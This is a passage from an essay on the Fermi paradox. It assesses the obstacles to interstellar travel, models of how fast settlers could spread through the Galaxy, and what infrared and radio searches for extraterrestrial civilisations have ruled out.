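At a tenth of light speed, a one-milligram grain of salt would hit a ship with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. Regis compared such a collision to a hydrogen bomb, but Beckstead calculated that the comparison could hold only at speeds extremely close to that of light. The most thorough paper he found on the subject advised planning for grains of a hundredth of a milligram, which would hit with the energy of about one kilogram of TNT.

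Armstrong and Sandberg gave their probe no shield at all. They asked instead how many copies a civilisation would have to launch so that one could be expected to arrive:

R = exp(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front, and ρ is the number of dangerous particles per unit of volume. Their product is the expected number of dangerous particles a probe will hit. If collisions are independent, the chance of hitting none is e^(−dAρ), and R is one divided by that chance.

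In their worst case, a probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre travels at 99 per cent of light speed to the most distant galaxy it can reach. They counted as dangerous any particle that would hit harder than a hand grenade, which at that speed means one of about a billionth of a gram or more. This gives an R of 31, meaning that each probe has a 1 in 31 chance of arriving. (Their text gives the distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but the calculation uses gigaparsecs, which are a thousand times larger and make it some 13 billion light-years.) They rounded up to 40 probes per galaxy "to guarantee that one arrives", but at those odds there is still about one chance in four that none of the 40 gets through.

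"Eternity in Six Hours" concedes that dust is so much denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies that launching directly from the Sun to other galaxies might be infeasible. It proposes staging posts a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. The dust matters for the hard travel hypothesis because a ship bound for another star has to fly through it.

A ship to Proxima faces less risk from collisions than the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's worst case, because its trip is about three billion times shorter and it can travel more slowly. At a tenth of light speed, a particle has to be about 1,200 times heavier than in the worst case to hit as hard as a grenade. Particles of at least that mass are some 370 times rarer in the distribution of grain sizes that Armstrong and Sandberg used.

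A ship's chance of avoiding a collision falls exponentially with its frontal area, A. A crewed ship with a front of 100 square metres would meet a million times as many particles as the probe. It could not rely on luck or spare copies, so it would need a shield. Sandberg told Beckstead that metal and graphene foils should be enough, and that a very slow ship could dig itself into a comet.

### What a living crew needs

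Dust and fuel are problems for any ship, but a crew adds others. Weightlessness weakens bones and muscles, and attempts to breed mice and fish in space have gone badly. Several of the articles Beckstead read concluded from this that people can never leave. They overlooked the obvious remedy of spinning the ship so that its outer wall serves as a floor.

Cosmic radiation is a harder problem, since it damages DNA and can cause cancer. A shell of water or plastic would block enough of it but would weigh at least 400 tons, according to a 2006 article by Eugene Parker that Beckstead quotes. A superconducting magnet might weigh only nine tons, though its field could harm the crew. Geoffrey Landis, a NASA physicist whom Beckstead also interviewed, thought magnetic shielding would work, but Stross doubted it because it would require enormous currents. Even if Stross is right, a 400-ton shell would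 make up less than half the mass of a 1,000-tonne ship.

The crew also has to live for decades on what it can recycle. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, the best-known attempt at this. Within two years, soil microbes had used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the managers had to pump more in. A starship's crew could not get more from outside. Nothing in physics rules out a stable closed ecosystem, but nobody has kept people alive in one for close to 42 years.

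Too few founders would mean inbreeding. A population with 50 breeding members loses about 1 per cent of its genetic variety in each generation, which adds up to more than half after 80 generations. A population with 500 loses about 8 per cent over the same period. The anthropologist John Moore estimated that 150 to 180 people would be enough for 60 to 80 generations, or about 2,000 years. Frozen embryos or sperm would allow a much smaller crew.

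Industry sets a far higher minimum population than genetics does, and Beckstead found this objection among the most compelling. Stross argued that our industrial civilisation, with its factories, schools and laboratories, probably depends on at least a billion people, and that he could hardly see how to replace it with fewer than hundreds of thousands. A colony that could outlive the Earth might need a ship that carries as many people as a nation. If 100,000 people travelled with 100 tonnes of ship each, reaching a tenth of light speed would take about 7,500 times the energy the world now uses in a year, not counting fuel for stopping. This is probably the best physical argument for the hard travel hypothesis, as long as the settlers are people who need an economy like ours when they arrive.

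### What a machine needs

Machines avoid most of these problems. They don't need gravity, air or a planet with oceans, and they don't age as humans do. Radiation still damages electronics, though Sandberg thought that shielding and error-correcting codes could prevent fatal failures. A machine also needs energy and protection from dust, has to keep working until it arrives, and must then be able to build an industry.

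Landis told Beckstead that settlement may require machines that run for hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of years, which few machines can do now. Repair systems might solve the problem, but nobody has built ones that last that long. Landis was not sure that anyone could, while Sandberg considered it a solvable engineering problem. Voyager 1 has the longest relevant record. In 2014 it had gone more than 36 years without a critical failure, which is nearly long enough for a 42-year trip but is little evidence that a machine could last through a 4,000-year one.

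Travel time is inversely proportional to speed, while kinetic energy grows with its square, so a slower ship takes longer but needs much less energy. At 1 per cent of light speed, the 1,000-tonne ship would reach Proxima in about 420 years, using less energy than the world now consumes in three days. Even with fission, its braking fuel would add less than a third to its mass. A grain of salt would hit it with the energy of one kilogram of TNT, compared with 100 kilograms at 10 per cent of light speed, but everything on board would have to last ten times as long.

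The hard travel hypothesis is true of machines only if travel is impractical at every speed. Fast trips would have to fail because of fuel or dust, and slow ones because the machines break down. At a few per cent of light speed, where a crossing takes a century or two, none of these obstacles looks decisive. A civilisation could also keep trying after failures, since it needs only one success.

### Daedalus and Starshot

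Engineers have studied a few designs in detail. The American Project Orion spent seven years and $10 million on a ship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked on it, wrote in 1965 that its troubles had been political from the beginning, and that it had left "a rather firm technical basis" for such vehicles. In the 1970s a British study, Project Daedalus, designed an uncrewed ship with a fusion rocket that could in theory reach 12 per cent of light speed, as *A Less Terrifying Universe?* notes. The ship had no way to stop, so it would have flown past its target star.

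Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, avoids the rocket equation by leaving the engine on the ground. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes a plan to shine lasers with a combined power of 100 gigawatts on a sail about four metres across, attached to a spacecraft about as heavy as a paperclip. After ten minutes the craft would be moving at 20 per cent of light speed, and it would pass Alpha Centauri about two decades later. Over those ten minutes, the beam would carry as much energy as the world uses in about three seconds.

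The lasers are the hardest part. About 100 million of them would have to shine in phase, and engineers have done this in the laboratory with tens. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, puts the array about 100,000 times beyond the state of the art. Scientific American quotes a current price of $100 per watt, at which the lasers alone would cost $10 trillion, and the price would have to fall to between one and five cents per watt. The sail must weigh about a gram and survive an acceleration more than 10,000 times Earth's gravity, and so far engineers have assembled suitable material only on a scale of millimetres. A laser of that power would also be a weapon, so other countries would have to trust its owner.

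Sending data home may be harder still. Benford gives the goal as 100 kilobytes, which could take decades to return. This difficulty matters for exploration, but it hardly helps explain the empty sky, because settlers would not need to report anything.

Milner pledged $100 million, but most of it never arrived. Scientific American reported in October 2025 that the funding and announcements had stopped. Pete Worden, the project's executive director, said he and his colleagues had put it on hold and were trying to pass parts of it on to others. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, disputed the magazine's account. He wrote that the project had paused in 2024 but had not been cancelled, and he estimated that its first phase had cost $25 million, not the $4.5 million the magazine gave. Benford led the project's sail team for several years, so he has a stake in the matter. But he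 and the magazine largely agree that the researchers found no fatal flaw in the basic plan. Benford adds that most of the solutions are still only concepts and need experiments.

*Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* (Williams, 2026) reported in September that students at Cornell University had published results from two light-sail experiments. *Interstellar Travel May Soon Be Within Reach* (McInnes, 2026) argued that our first probes to another star could be small ones with sails driven by lasers or sunlight.

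A Starshot craft could not start a settlement, because it would be far too light to carry a factory and would cross the Alpha Centauri system without slowing down. Heavier craft are possible at lower speeds. According to Benford, speed in the most economical designs falls with the fourth root of mass, so a craft 16 times as heavy would travel half as fast. By that rule, a craft 30 times as heavy as Starshot's could still reach 8 or 9 per cent of light speed, but it would also need a way to slow down.

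### Has anyone shown that it is impossible?

Beckstead spent 36 hours looking for arguments that interstellar settlement can never happen. He found several books and academic papers by people who considered it possible, and none that argued it was impossible in principle. The sceptical articles he found were mostly journalism, and many ignored well-known replies. The US National Research Council wrote in a long report that nobody can yet say whether settlements could outlive the human presence on Earth.

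Perhaps only enthusiasts write about the subject. Beckstead considered this and answered that, in that case, good objections should have turned up among experts in neighbouring fields, such as researchers at NASA. But Landis had told him that most people at NASA hadn't thought deeply about the question, so their silence is weak evidence. It is more telling that Stross, whom several people recommended to Beckstead as the best critic, knew of no critique more developed than his own.

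Stross's position was also narrower than his reputation suggests. He told Beckstead that settlement by living humans looks extremely challenging, but that he saw no insurmountable obstacle given advanced AI or human minds copied into computers. He was unsure whether either was possible even in principle. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the larger doubt today may be whether a machine can build a working industry from an asteroid.

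Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, was far more confident. He told Beckstead that known physics allows travel at a few percent of light speed, enough to reach the nearest stars in decades, and that he could imagine no plausible discovery that would make settlement impossible. "Decades" is optimistic, since Proxima is 85 years away even at 5 percent of light speed. Zubrin also dismissed the radiation problem by pointing to submarine crews who live close to nuclear reactors. That comparison is poor because a reactor is in one place behind its own shield, while cosmic rays come from every direction.

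Zubrin and Stross disagree less than they seem to, because Zubrin was mostly talking about what physics permits, and Stross about what a human colony would need and who would pay for it. Landis added that there might be obstacles nobody has thought of, and that the empty sky is a reason to suspect one.

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* makes a newer sceptical case, that every civilisation's technology levels off not far above our own and never commands the energy for large projects in space. The paper cites signs of a slowdown on Earth, including less disruptive patents and a fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. These are weak evidence for a permanent limit, since they cover a few decades on one planet, and the world's total energy supply still grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. The paper also grants that current technology may be enough to reach the nearest stars, though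 very slowly. It explains the lack of settlers mainly by supposing that civilisations get bored with what their probes find and start to fear the probes.

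## How long it would take to settle a galaxy

A ship that needs decades or centuries to reach the next star could still cross the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age. The Galaxy is 100,000 light-years across and more than ten billion years old. At a tenth of light speed, a ship would cross it in a million years, about one ten-thousandth of that age. At a hundredth of light speed, it would take ten million years, or about a thousandth. Even at the speed of New Horizons, it would take 2.2 billion years, roughly a fifth of the Galaxy's age.

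Settlers would probably cross the Galaxy in hops, building up an industry at each star before sending new ships to another nearby star. At 10 light-years per hop, the crossing would take 10,000 hops. The table shows how long this would take with pauses of different lengths between hops.

| Ship speed | No pause | 1,000-year pauses | 10,000-year pauses | 100,000-year pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
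| 10 per cent of light speed | 1 million years | 11 million | 101 million | 1 billion |
| 1 per cent of light speed | 10 million years | 20 million | 110 million | 1 billion |
| New Horizons | 2.2 billion years | 2.2 billion | 2.3 billion | 3.2 billion |

When settlers pause for a long time between hops, the speed of their ships hardly matters. Even the slowest combination of ship speed and pause length takes only about a third of the Galaxy's age. The crossing would last ten billion years only if each hop, including the pause, took a million years. Slow travel alone therefore does not explain the empty sky. Something would also have to stop the settlers or make their pauses extraordinarily long.

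### Hart's wave and Newman and Sagan's diffusion

Hart imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, whose colonies would then send out expeditions of their own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would expand in a sphere at a tenth of the speed of light and cover most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. If each pause lasted as long as a voyage, the time would double. In this model, any civilization that set out more than about two million years ago would have reached Earth by now.

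Hart's pauses would last about 200 years, the time a ship takes to travel 20 light-years at a tenth of light speed. A shipload of people would have about as long as has passed since the Industrial Revolution to become a society that can launch starships. Eric Jones simulated settlement driven by population growth and, according to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, found that the frontier moved at 6 per cent of the speed of the ships. With ships at a tenth of light speed, the frontier would cross the Galaxy in about 17 million years, still a small fraction of the Galaxy's age.

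Newman and Sagan (1978) argued in *Galactic Civilizations*, an early version of a paper they published in 1981, that settlement would spread far more slowly. They described American exploration of the Solar System as a distant result of Phoenician exploration. The Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Spain, and the Spanish reached America. Each colony needed centuries or millennia before it could start its own ventures.

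They modelled settlers with the mathematics of animal populations, which multiply until they fill their surroundings and spread from crowded places to emptier ones. In the version with population growth, the speed of the frontier is roughly

√(D × γ),

where γ is the population's yearly growth rate and D measures how far and how readily people move to other systems. If growth is a hundred times slower, the frontier moves at a tenth of the speed. Faster ships make little difference once the wait between voyages is longer than the voyages themselves.

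Newman and Sagan expected slow population growth everywhere because no civilisation can solve overcrowding by emigrating. A population growing at 2 per cent a year becomes about 400 million times larger in a thousand years, but settlers spreading at the speed of light would reach only about ten million stars in that time. Any civilisation that lasts must therefore keep its numbers nearly constant. Newman and Sagan also assumed that only worlds on the frontier send out colonists, because the crowded worlds behind it have no resources to spare.

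On these assumptions, settlers from the nearest other civilisation could have reached Earth only if that civilisation had lasted more than 30 million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues report that the figure in the later work is three million years. With no population growth, the figure in the 1978 version is 13 billion years, close to the age of the universe. Newman and Sagan thought it implausible that a civilisation would keep colonising for so long, and concluded that nobody has visited us because there are too many worlds to settle. Drake took their result to mean that settling the whole Galaxy would take about as long as the Galaxy has existed.

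Their frontier is surprisingly slow. They estimated that if the Galaxy contained a million civilisations, neighbours would be about 82 light-years apart. A frontier that took 30 million years to cover that distance would move at less than one kilometre per second, much slower than the roughly 30 kilometres per second at which nearby stars drift past one another.

Slow growth on full worlds also doesn't imply slow growth on empty ones. If a thousand settlers increased by 1 per cent a year, they would number a billion after 1,400 years, and could then stop growing. Population pressure is a doubtful motive anyway. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues note that emigration between stars would hardly relieve overcrowding at home. People might leave for other reasons, and self-replicating probes could spread even if no planet were crowded.

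### Landis's pockets

In 1998 the NASA physicist Geoffrey Landis, who later spoke to Beckstead, proposed a model in which ships have a maximum range and some settlements permanently stop sending them. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) explains that he based it on percolation theory, which mathematicians developed to study how liquids spread through porous materials.

How far settlement spreads depends on the share of settlements that keep sending out ships. In a simple model, stars form a cubic grid and each has six neighbours within range. If fewer than about 31 per cent of settlements continue, every expansion eventually ends, surrounded by settlements that have stopped. If the share is slightly higher, an expansion can go on indefinitely but leaves large empty pockets. If nearly all settlements continue, they leave hardly any gaps.

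The Earth could therefore remain unvisited if every expansion ended before it reached us, or if one passed us and left the Sun in an unsettled pocket. This requires much less agreement than most explanations based on motives, since every expansion in the example would end even if up to 31 per cent of settlements wanted to expand.

But a pocket stays unsettled only if every settlement around it has stopped expanding for good and the stars stay where they are. A star moving at 30 kilometres per second relative to its neighbours travels about 100 light-years in a million years. Some stars would therefore carry settlers into the pocket, and the Sun would drift out of it.

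### Stars that carry their settlers

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included the motions of stars in their model. Ships in the model have a limited speed and range, each settlement waits before it launches another ship, and only some star systems are suitable for settlement. They called the shortage of suitable worlds the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which settlers reach a habitable planet and find that they cannot live there.

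If the stars stood still, this shortage could stop an expansion. At the density of stars near the Sun, ships with a range of 10 light-years could reach nearly all the suitable systems only if these made up about 38 per cent of all systems. With a range of 20 light-years, about 5 per cent would be enough. But the stars move, so a settlement with no suitable system in range can wait until one drifts close enough. Even if the ships add almost no speed, the fastest stars carry the frontier at about 100 kilometres per second, and it crosses the Galaxy within 300 million years. The figure of 2.2 billion years for New Horizons is too high because it treats the stars as fixed.

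Filling the Galaxy takes longer than crossing it, but not long enough to explain the empty sky. Going from one settled system to 100 billion takes about 36 doublings, so ten billion years is enough if each doubling takes less than about 270 million years. If every system were suitable, settlement would be slower than that only if ships had a range of less than 0.071 light-years, about a sixtieth of the distance to Proxima Centauri.

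Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore looked for a way in which the Earth could be unvisited even though settlers had already crossed the Galaxy. They supposed that settlements die, or permanently stop sending out ships. Once births and deaths balance, the share of suitable systems that are occupied is

X = 1 − (time between launches ÷ lifetime of a settlement).

If settlements last a million years and launch a ship every 250,000 years, three-quarters of the suitable systems are occupied. If they typically die before launching a ship, the formula gives an occupied share of zero. In some simulations, though, small clusters of systems survived even then, because neighbours kept resettling one another while the space around them stayed empty.

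The Earth could be between visits, or outside a cluster of settled systems. If 3 per cent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, one model gives about a 10 per cent chance that nobody has settled here in the past million years. In one simulation with clusters, the chance was 89 per cent.

If visits are independent, the chance that Earth goes unvisited falls quickly over periods longer than a million years. A 10 per cent chance of no visits in one million years becomes one in ten billion over ten million years. An 89 per cent chance falls to about 31 per cent over ten million years and to one in 115,000 over a hundred million. These explanations therefore probably require earlier settlers whose traces geological processes have erased. Such erasure is plausible for a settlement that lasted 10,000 years, four billion years ago, but settlers who stayed for long or changed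 the planet much would probably have altered the history of life.

The model also gives every settlement the same range and typical lifetime. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge that real settlements would differ and that the fastest expanders would probably dominate. Self-replicating probes would be less limited by the Aurora effect, because they need asteroids rather than habitable planets.

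Because stars move, a civilisation could also come near us without settling anywhere. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (Zuckerman, 2026) estimates that about two million old, single, Sun-like stars have passed within 100 light-years of us in the past two billion years. Throughout that time, anyone with a large space telescope could have told from the Earth's oxygen that it was inhabited. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would have covered 100 light-years in 10,000 years. Since nobody has found such a probe, Zuckerman infers that the Galaxy has fewer than about 10,000 civilisations interested in making contact.

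This limit is weaker than it sounds. With exactly 10,000 such civilisations, we should expect one probe, but the chance of none would still be 37 per cent. The inference also assumes that an old probe would still be near the Earth and that we would have noticed it. But it does not depend on population growth or chains of colonies, so Newman and Sagan's slow frontier does not undermine it.

### Arrivals from other galaxies

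Armstrong and Sandberg extended the question to other galaxies. In their plan, a civilisation launches one or more probes directly at every galaxy within reach, and each probe that arrives builds others for the stars there. Two or three generations of probes are enough to reach nearly every star. In their most demanding case, launching the 30-gram payloads takes six hours of the Sun's energy output, collected at one-third efficiency. With Freitas's 500-tonne payload, the same launches take 11,400 years of that output, which is still short compared with the journey.

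They then ran the calculation backwards to find how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now.

| Launch date | At 50 per cent of light speed | At 80 per cent | At 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 galaxies | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 9.6 million | 17 million |
| 3 billion years ago | 11 million | 38 million | 65 million |
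| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 245 million | 388 million |

These numbers make it much harder to put the Earth's isolation down to luck. If galaxies produced one expanding civilisation each on average, about 37 per cent of them would have none, and ours could easily be among those. But if 2.6 million galaxies could have sent probes here, and only one in a million produced a civilisation that did, we should still expect between two and three arrivals on average, and the chance of none would be about 8 per cent. The absence of extraterrestrials on the Earth is therefore evidence about millions of galaxies, even without a telescope survey of any of them.

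Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that several of the usual explanations of the silence have to be stronger than people had thought. For example, intelligent life would have to be even rarer, or civilisations would have to destroy themselves even more reliably. The extra galaxies hardly affect the idea that an early civilisation's probes are already here and keep others from spreading. Otherwise, they increase the size of the Great Filter without showing where it lies.

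Settling other galaxies also depends on fast and extremely durable probes. Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about dust and engine efficiency the weakest. They thought probes would have difficulty travelling beyond our small group of galaxies if intergalactic space contained ten times as many large grains as they assumed. A slower probe would face less danger from each grain, but at a tenth of light speed it would need 25 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Travel between galaxies may therefore be impractical even if travel between stars is not.

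### Why one exception may be enough

Hart argued that civilisations able to spread would leave the sky empty only if all of them, at all times, wanted to stay at home. If ten billion civilisations have reached our stage and only one in a million ever wants to expand, 10,000 would still want to. This argument is weaker if civilisations are rare. If the Galaxy has had only three, they might all have stayed at home by chance, but then most of the filter would be in our past.

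But an expansion continues only if each settlement founds, on average, more than one other, so a single departure is not enough. The exception has to be a civilisation whose colonies also keep expanding, or one that sends out probes designed to keep copying themselves.

Armstrong and Sandberg thought such exceptions likely because a civilisation contains many groups. Some might want to spread for religious or ethical reasons, to protect themselves from disasters, or to stop a rival from taking everything. Others might want to escape from their rulers, who might then send out probes of their own to get there first. Drake mentions, however, that a government might fear an attack by its own colonies. That is a good reason not to pay for them, but it would not stop refugees from leaving.

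Newman and Sagan suggested that people who no longer aged might avoid dangerous voyages, and that natural selection would favour caution among those who stayed home. But the colonies would descend from the few who left, so selection there might favour risk-taking.

### Boredom and sustainable growth

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, the astrophysicist Robin Corbet uses the term "radical mundanity" for his combination of limited technology, boredom and civilisations' fear of their own probes. He supposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, and that each stops exploring once it has met about 100 others at its own level.

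In Corbet's example, exploration advances at a thousandth of the speed of light. A civilisation meets its hundredth neighbour after about 1.85 million years, some 1,800 light-years from home. By then it has explored about 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

Any one civilisation would therefore leave most of the Galaxy unexplored, but many civilisations together would not. If 100,000 civilisations each explore a thousandth of the Galaxy, an average place will have been explored by about 100 of them, so we should expect many probes to have come through our neighbourhood. Corbet suggests that civilisations might detect their neighbours' stray radio signals and lose interest before they send any probes, or that a planet like ours might not be interesting enough to visit. Either would help explain the absence of probes, but only if it applied to almost every civilisation.

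A limit on technology would apply to everyone, so Hart's reply doesn't affect that part of the proposal. But Corbet's limit still allows slow interstellar travel, which is enough to settle the Galaxy. The proposal therefore also relies on civilisations getting bored with exploring, and boredom varies. If one civilisation in 10,000 never lost interest, ten of the 100,000 would go on exploring. Corbet suggests that the weakest part of the proposal may be the need for enough civilisations to make exploration dull, or for all of them to decide against self-replicating probes. Boredom would also matter less to a civilisation that wanted energy or a place to live, since a dull star can supply both.

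Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that limits on sustainable growth also limit the expansion of civilisations. Rapid growth has to end. According to *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025), if humanity's power use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's output in roughly 3,000 years.

But settling the Galaxy doesn't require rapid growth. To go from one settled system to 100 billion in ten million years, a civilisation would need an average growth rate of only 0.00025 per cent a year. A home planet could keep its population and energy use constant, as long as it occasionally sent out a ship. The limit on growth would explain the silence only if sustainable civilisations didn't send out even occasional ships.

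### Civilisations near black holes

Reiss and Feng propose that advanced civilisations move to places where time passes more slowly than in the rest of the Galaxy. Near Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the Galaxy's centre, a civilisation could live in an orbit where one year passes for about every 100 elsewhere. Travellers could visit a star 100 light-years away and return a few years later, both by their own clocks and by the clocks at home. About a million stars lie within that distance. A more powerful civilisation could live on ships travelling so close to the speed of light that time on board runs up to 10,000 times slower. Its people could cross the Galaxy in about a century of their own time.

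Such civilisations would visit us less often. If they sent an expedition every year by their own clocks, one would arrive here every 10,000 years. That would still be about 450,000 expeditions since the Earth formed, and Reiss and Feng concede that many civilisations could make up for the lower frequency.

They put more weight on the danger to the ships. At such speeds, a 100-kilogram object would hit a ship with about as much energy as the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. An enemy who knew the route could therefore destroy the ship easily, so its people would have good reason to hide.

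Hiding might explain why we see no ships, but not why nobody settled ordinary stars. For this explanation to work, every civilisation would have to move to Sagittarius A*, and none could leave behind a group that kept expanding. Reiss and Feng expect civilisations far from the centre to be less inclined to go there. They also imagine automated stations at stars along the routes to push the fast ships, so the larger civilisations they describe would already have spread through much of the Galaxy.

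### A rule that someone enforces

An early civilisation could use force to stop later ones from settling the galaxy. Newman and Sagan imagined a "Codex Galactica" that forbids anyone to colonise or contact inhabited planets. Armstrong and Sandberg noted that a single civilisation could place probes throughout a large region and program them to stop later civilisations from building their own, whatever their motives.

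This is the best answer to Hart's reply, but it assumes that one civilisation has already spread and has hidden its probes and its rule from us ever since. If that were true, the silence would not show that expansion is difficult or that civilisations usually die out. Our own chance of expanding would depend on what the probes allow.

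## What astronomers have and have not ruled out

The second premise of the argument concerns only visible expansion, so it would still be true if the Galaxy contained thousands of civilisations that had never left home. Astronomers have fairly good evidence that no civilisation is capturing most of the starlight of a nearby galaxy. They have weaker evidence about large structures around single stars, and very little about radio signals or small probes.

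### Galaxies with too much infrared light

If a civilisation captured much of its galaxy's starlight, the galaxy would look unusually faint in visible light and bright in the infrared, as a star inside a Dyson swarm would. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for such galaxies among about 100,000 that NASA's WISE satellite had observed. They found no civilisation that was turning more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight into heat, and only 50 galaxies were bright enough in the infrared for the share to exceed 50 per cent. Dust warmed by stars also glows in the infrared and probably explains those 50, which include Arp 220, a dusty pair of merging galaxies.

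In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) called this limit weak because 85 per cent is close to the most that any civilisation could use. Even so, finding no such civilisation in 100,000 galaxies means, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one galaxy in 33,000 has one. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is fewer than one such civilisation for every 3 × 10¹⁵ stars, which already implies a very large filter. The figure of one in 10²² implies a larger filter, but it depends on the assumption that the rest of the observable universe is as empty as the galaxies astronomers have checked.

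A newer search covers far fewer galaxies but could detect engineering on a much smaller scale. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies in 24 wavelength bands. They used each galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light to estimate how many stars it has and how much dust those stars can heat, then predicted its natural infrared glow and looked for an excess. In tests with simulated swarms, the method could detect one that captured 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight in an old galaxy where few stars still form, but in a dusty spiral the swarm had to capture about 20 per cent. The light of all 129 galaxies could be explained without a swarm, and they inferred that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

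Two other searches have more impressive numbers but serious limitations. In 2016 Lacki found no fully enclosed galaxy among about three million, but that search could only detect galaxies hidden behind a screen almost as cold as empty space. In 2026 Huang and colleagues used some 20,000 galaxies to put the share of starlight captured below 1.7 to 2.9 per cent, but they based this on the sample's median and the Milky Way's starlight instead of measuring each galaxy's share. They also left out galaxies whose infrared colours resembled those of a heavily engineered galaxy.

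Infrared searches can also miss waste heat from very cold sources. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a civilisation trying to make its energy last would run its computers as cold as possible, so its waste heat would appear at submillimetre wavelengths, which are longer than infrared.

The larger gap is that settlers might use little energy. Curtis and colleagues imagined an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method on the Sun's surroundings. The astronomer would confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within roughly 16 to 33 light-years. If every star near the Sun had a civilisation like ours, their combined heat would still be about 10¹⁷ times too faint to detect. The surveys of other galaxies therefore rule out enormous energy use, but they could miss a civilisation that had settled a whole galaxy.

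### Seven stars and the galaxies behind them

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years for the infrared glow of Dyson swarms and found seven candidates, labelled A to G. All seven are red dwarfs, smaller and cooler than the Sun. Their extra infrared light was consistent with swarms capturing 7 to 17 per cent of the starlight. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the project's third paper, found that the stars were otherwise normal red dwarfs, and added three weaker candidates, H, I and J.

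The extra light probably comes from distant galaxies behind the stars. WISE's images at the relevant wavelengths blur together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a dusty galaxy almost directly behind a star looks like part of it. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G, and later observations showed that the one near G was the active centre of a distant galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked the other nine against older images. They found strong evidence of a background galaxy at B and C, suggestive evidence at A, and ambiguous evidence at H and J. They found no clear sign of one at D, E, F or I.

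Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have since settled two of those four. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the project's fourth paper, reported that D and E each have a galaxy about one arcsecond away, and traced the extra infrared light to those galaxies. A swarm would have been about a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star. Since older images had shown no galaxy near D or E, the lack of a visible galaxy at F and I does little to support them as candidates.

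Suazo and colleagues had expected only two or three such coincidences, because they applied a chance of about 1 in 80,000 per star to only the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But as Zackrisson and colleagues explain, WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added to their light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases, though the search would have rejected many of them for other reasons.

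If every candidate is a false alarm and the search would have caught every swarm of this kind, then fewer than one star in 1.7 million has a swarm, with 95 per cent confidence. A galaxy of 200 billion stars could still contain nearly 120,000 of them. The real limit is weaker, because the search may discard real swarms when it tries to exclude dusty young stars, which can look similar.

### Radio and laser signals

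Astronomers can miss a strong signal if they search at the wrong frequency or on the wrong day. Wright and colleagues treated a signal's properties, such as its direction, strength, frequency and repetition rate, as the dimensions of a space, and calculated how much of that space astronomers had searched. It covers transmitters within 33,000 light-years that appear at least as powerful as the planetary radar at the Arecibo observatory, at frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, with signals that repeat at least once a year. The radio searches they counted had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the space. This is like having examined about 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans, the volume of a small swimming pool.

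*The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) describes an earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues that ranged from 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The lower figure applies if transmitters last 100 years, and the higher one if they last three billion.

Searches have grown since 2018. Wright and colleagues counted 692 stars from Breakthrough Listen, a large radio survey. The survey had looked for continuous narrow signals between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz, and could have detected a transmitter about half as powerful as Arecibo's at any of those stars. Zuckerman cites a 2020 analysis that raised the number of stars to 288,315, and a few newer programmes cover more than a million. But even if the searched fraction grew a thousandfold, it would be only 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

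The fraction is a poor guide to the chance that we have missed something. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the fraction gives every part of the space equal weight, although much of the space may have almost no chance of containing a signal. If civilisations that wanted attention all chose the same obvious frequency, a search at that frequency would tell us far more than its share of the space suggests.

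Zuckerman argues that ordinary astronomy would already have revealed some kinds of nearby civilisation. A civilisation 650 light-years away that wanted to contact us could aim a 60-megawatt beam at the Earth's orbit from an array of antennas 1,000 kilometres across. In the VLASS radio survey, its star would look about ten times as bright as the Crab Nebula, one of the brightest radio sources in the sky. The large radio surveys have reported no nearby, old, Sun-like stars. But they cover only part of the radio spectrum, so Zuckerman thinks it is too early to estimate how many such civilisations there could be.

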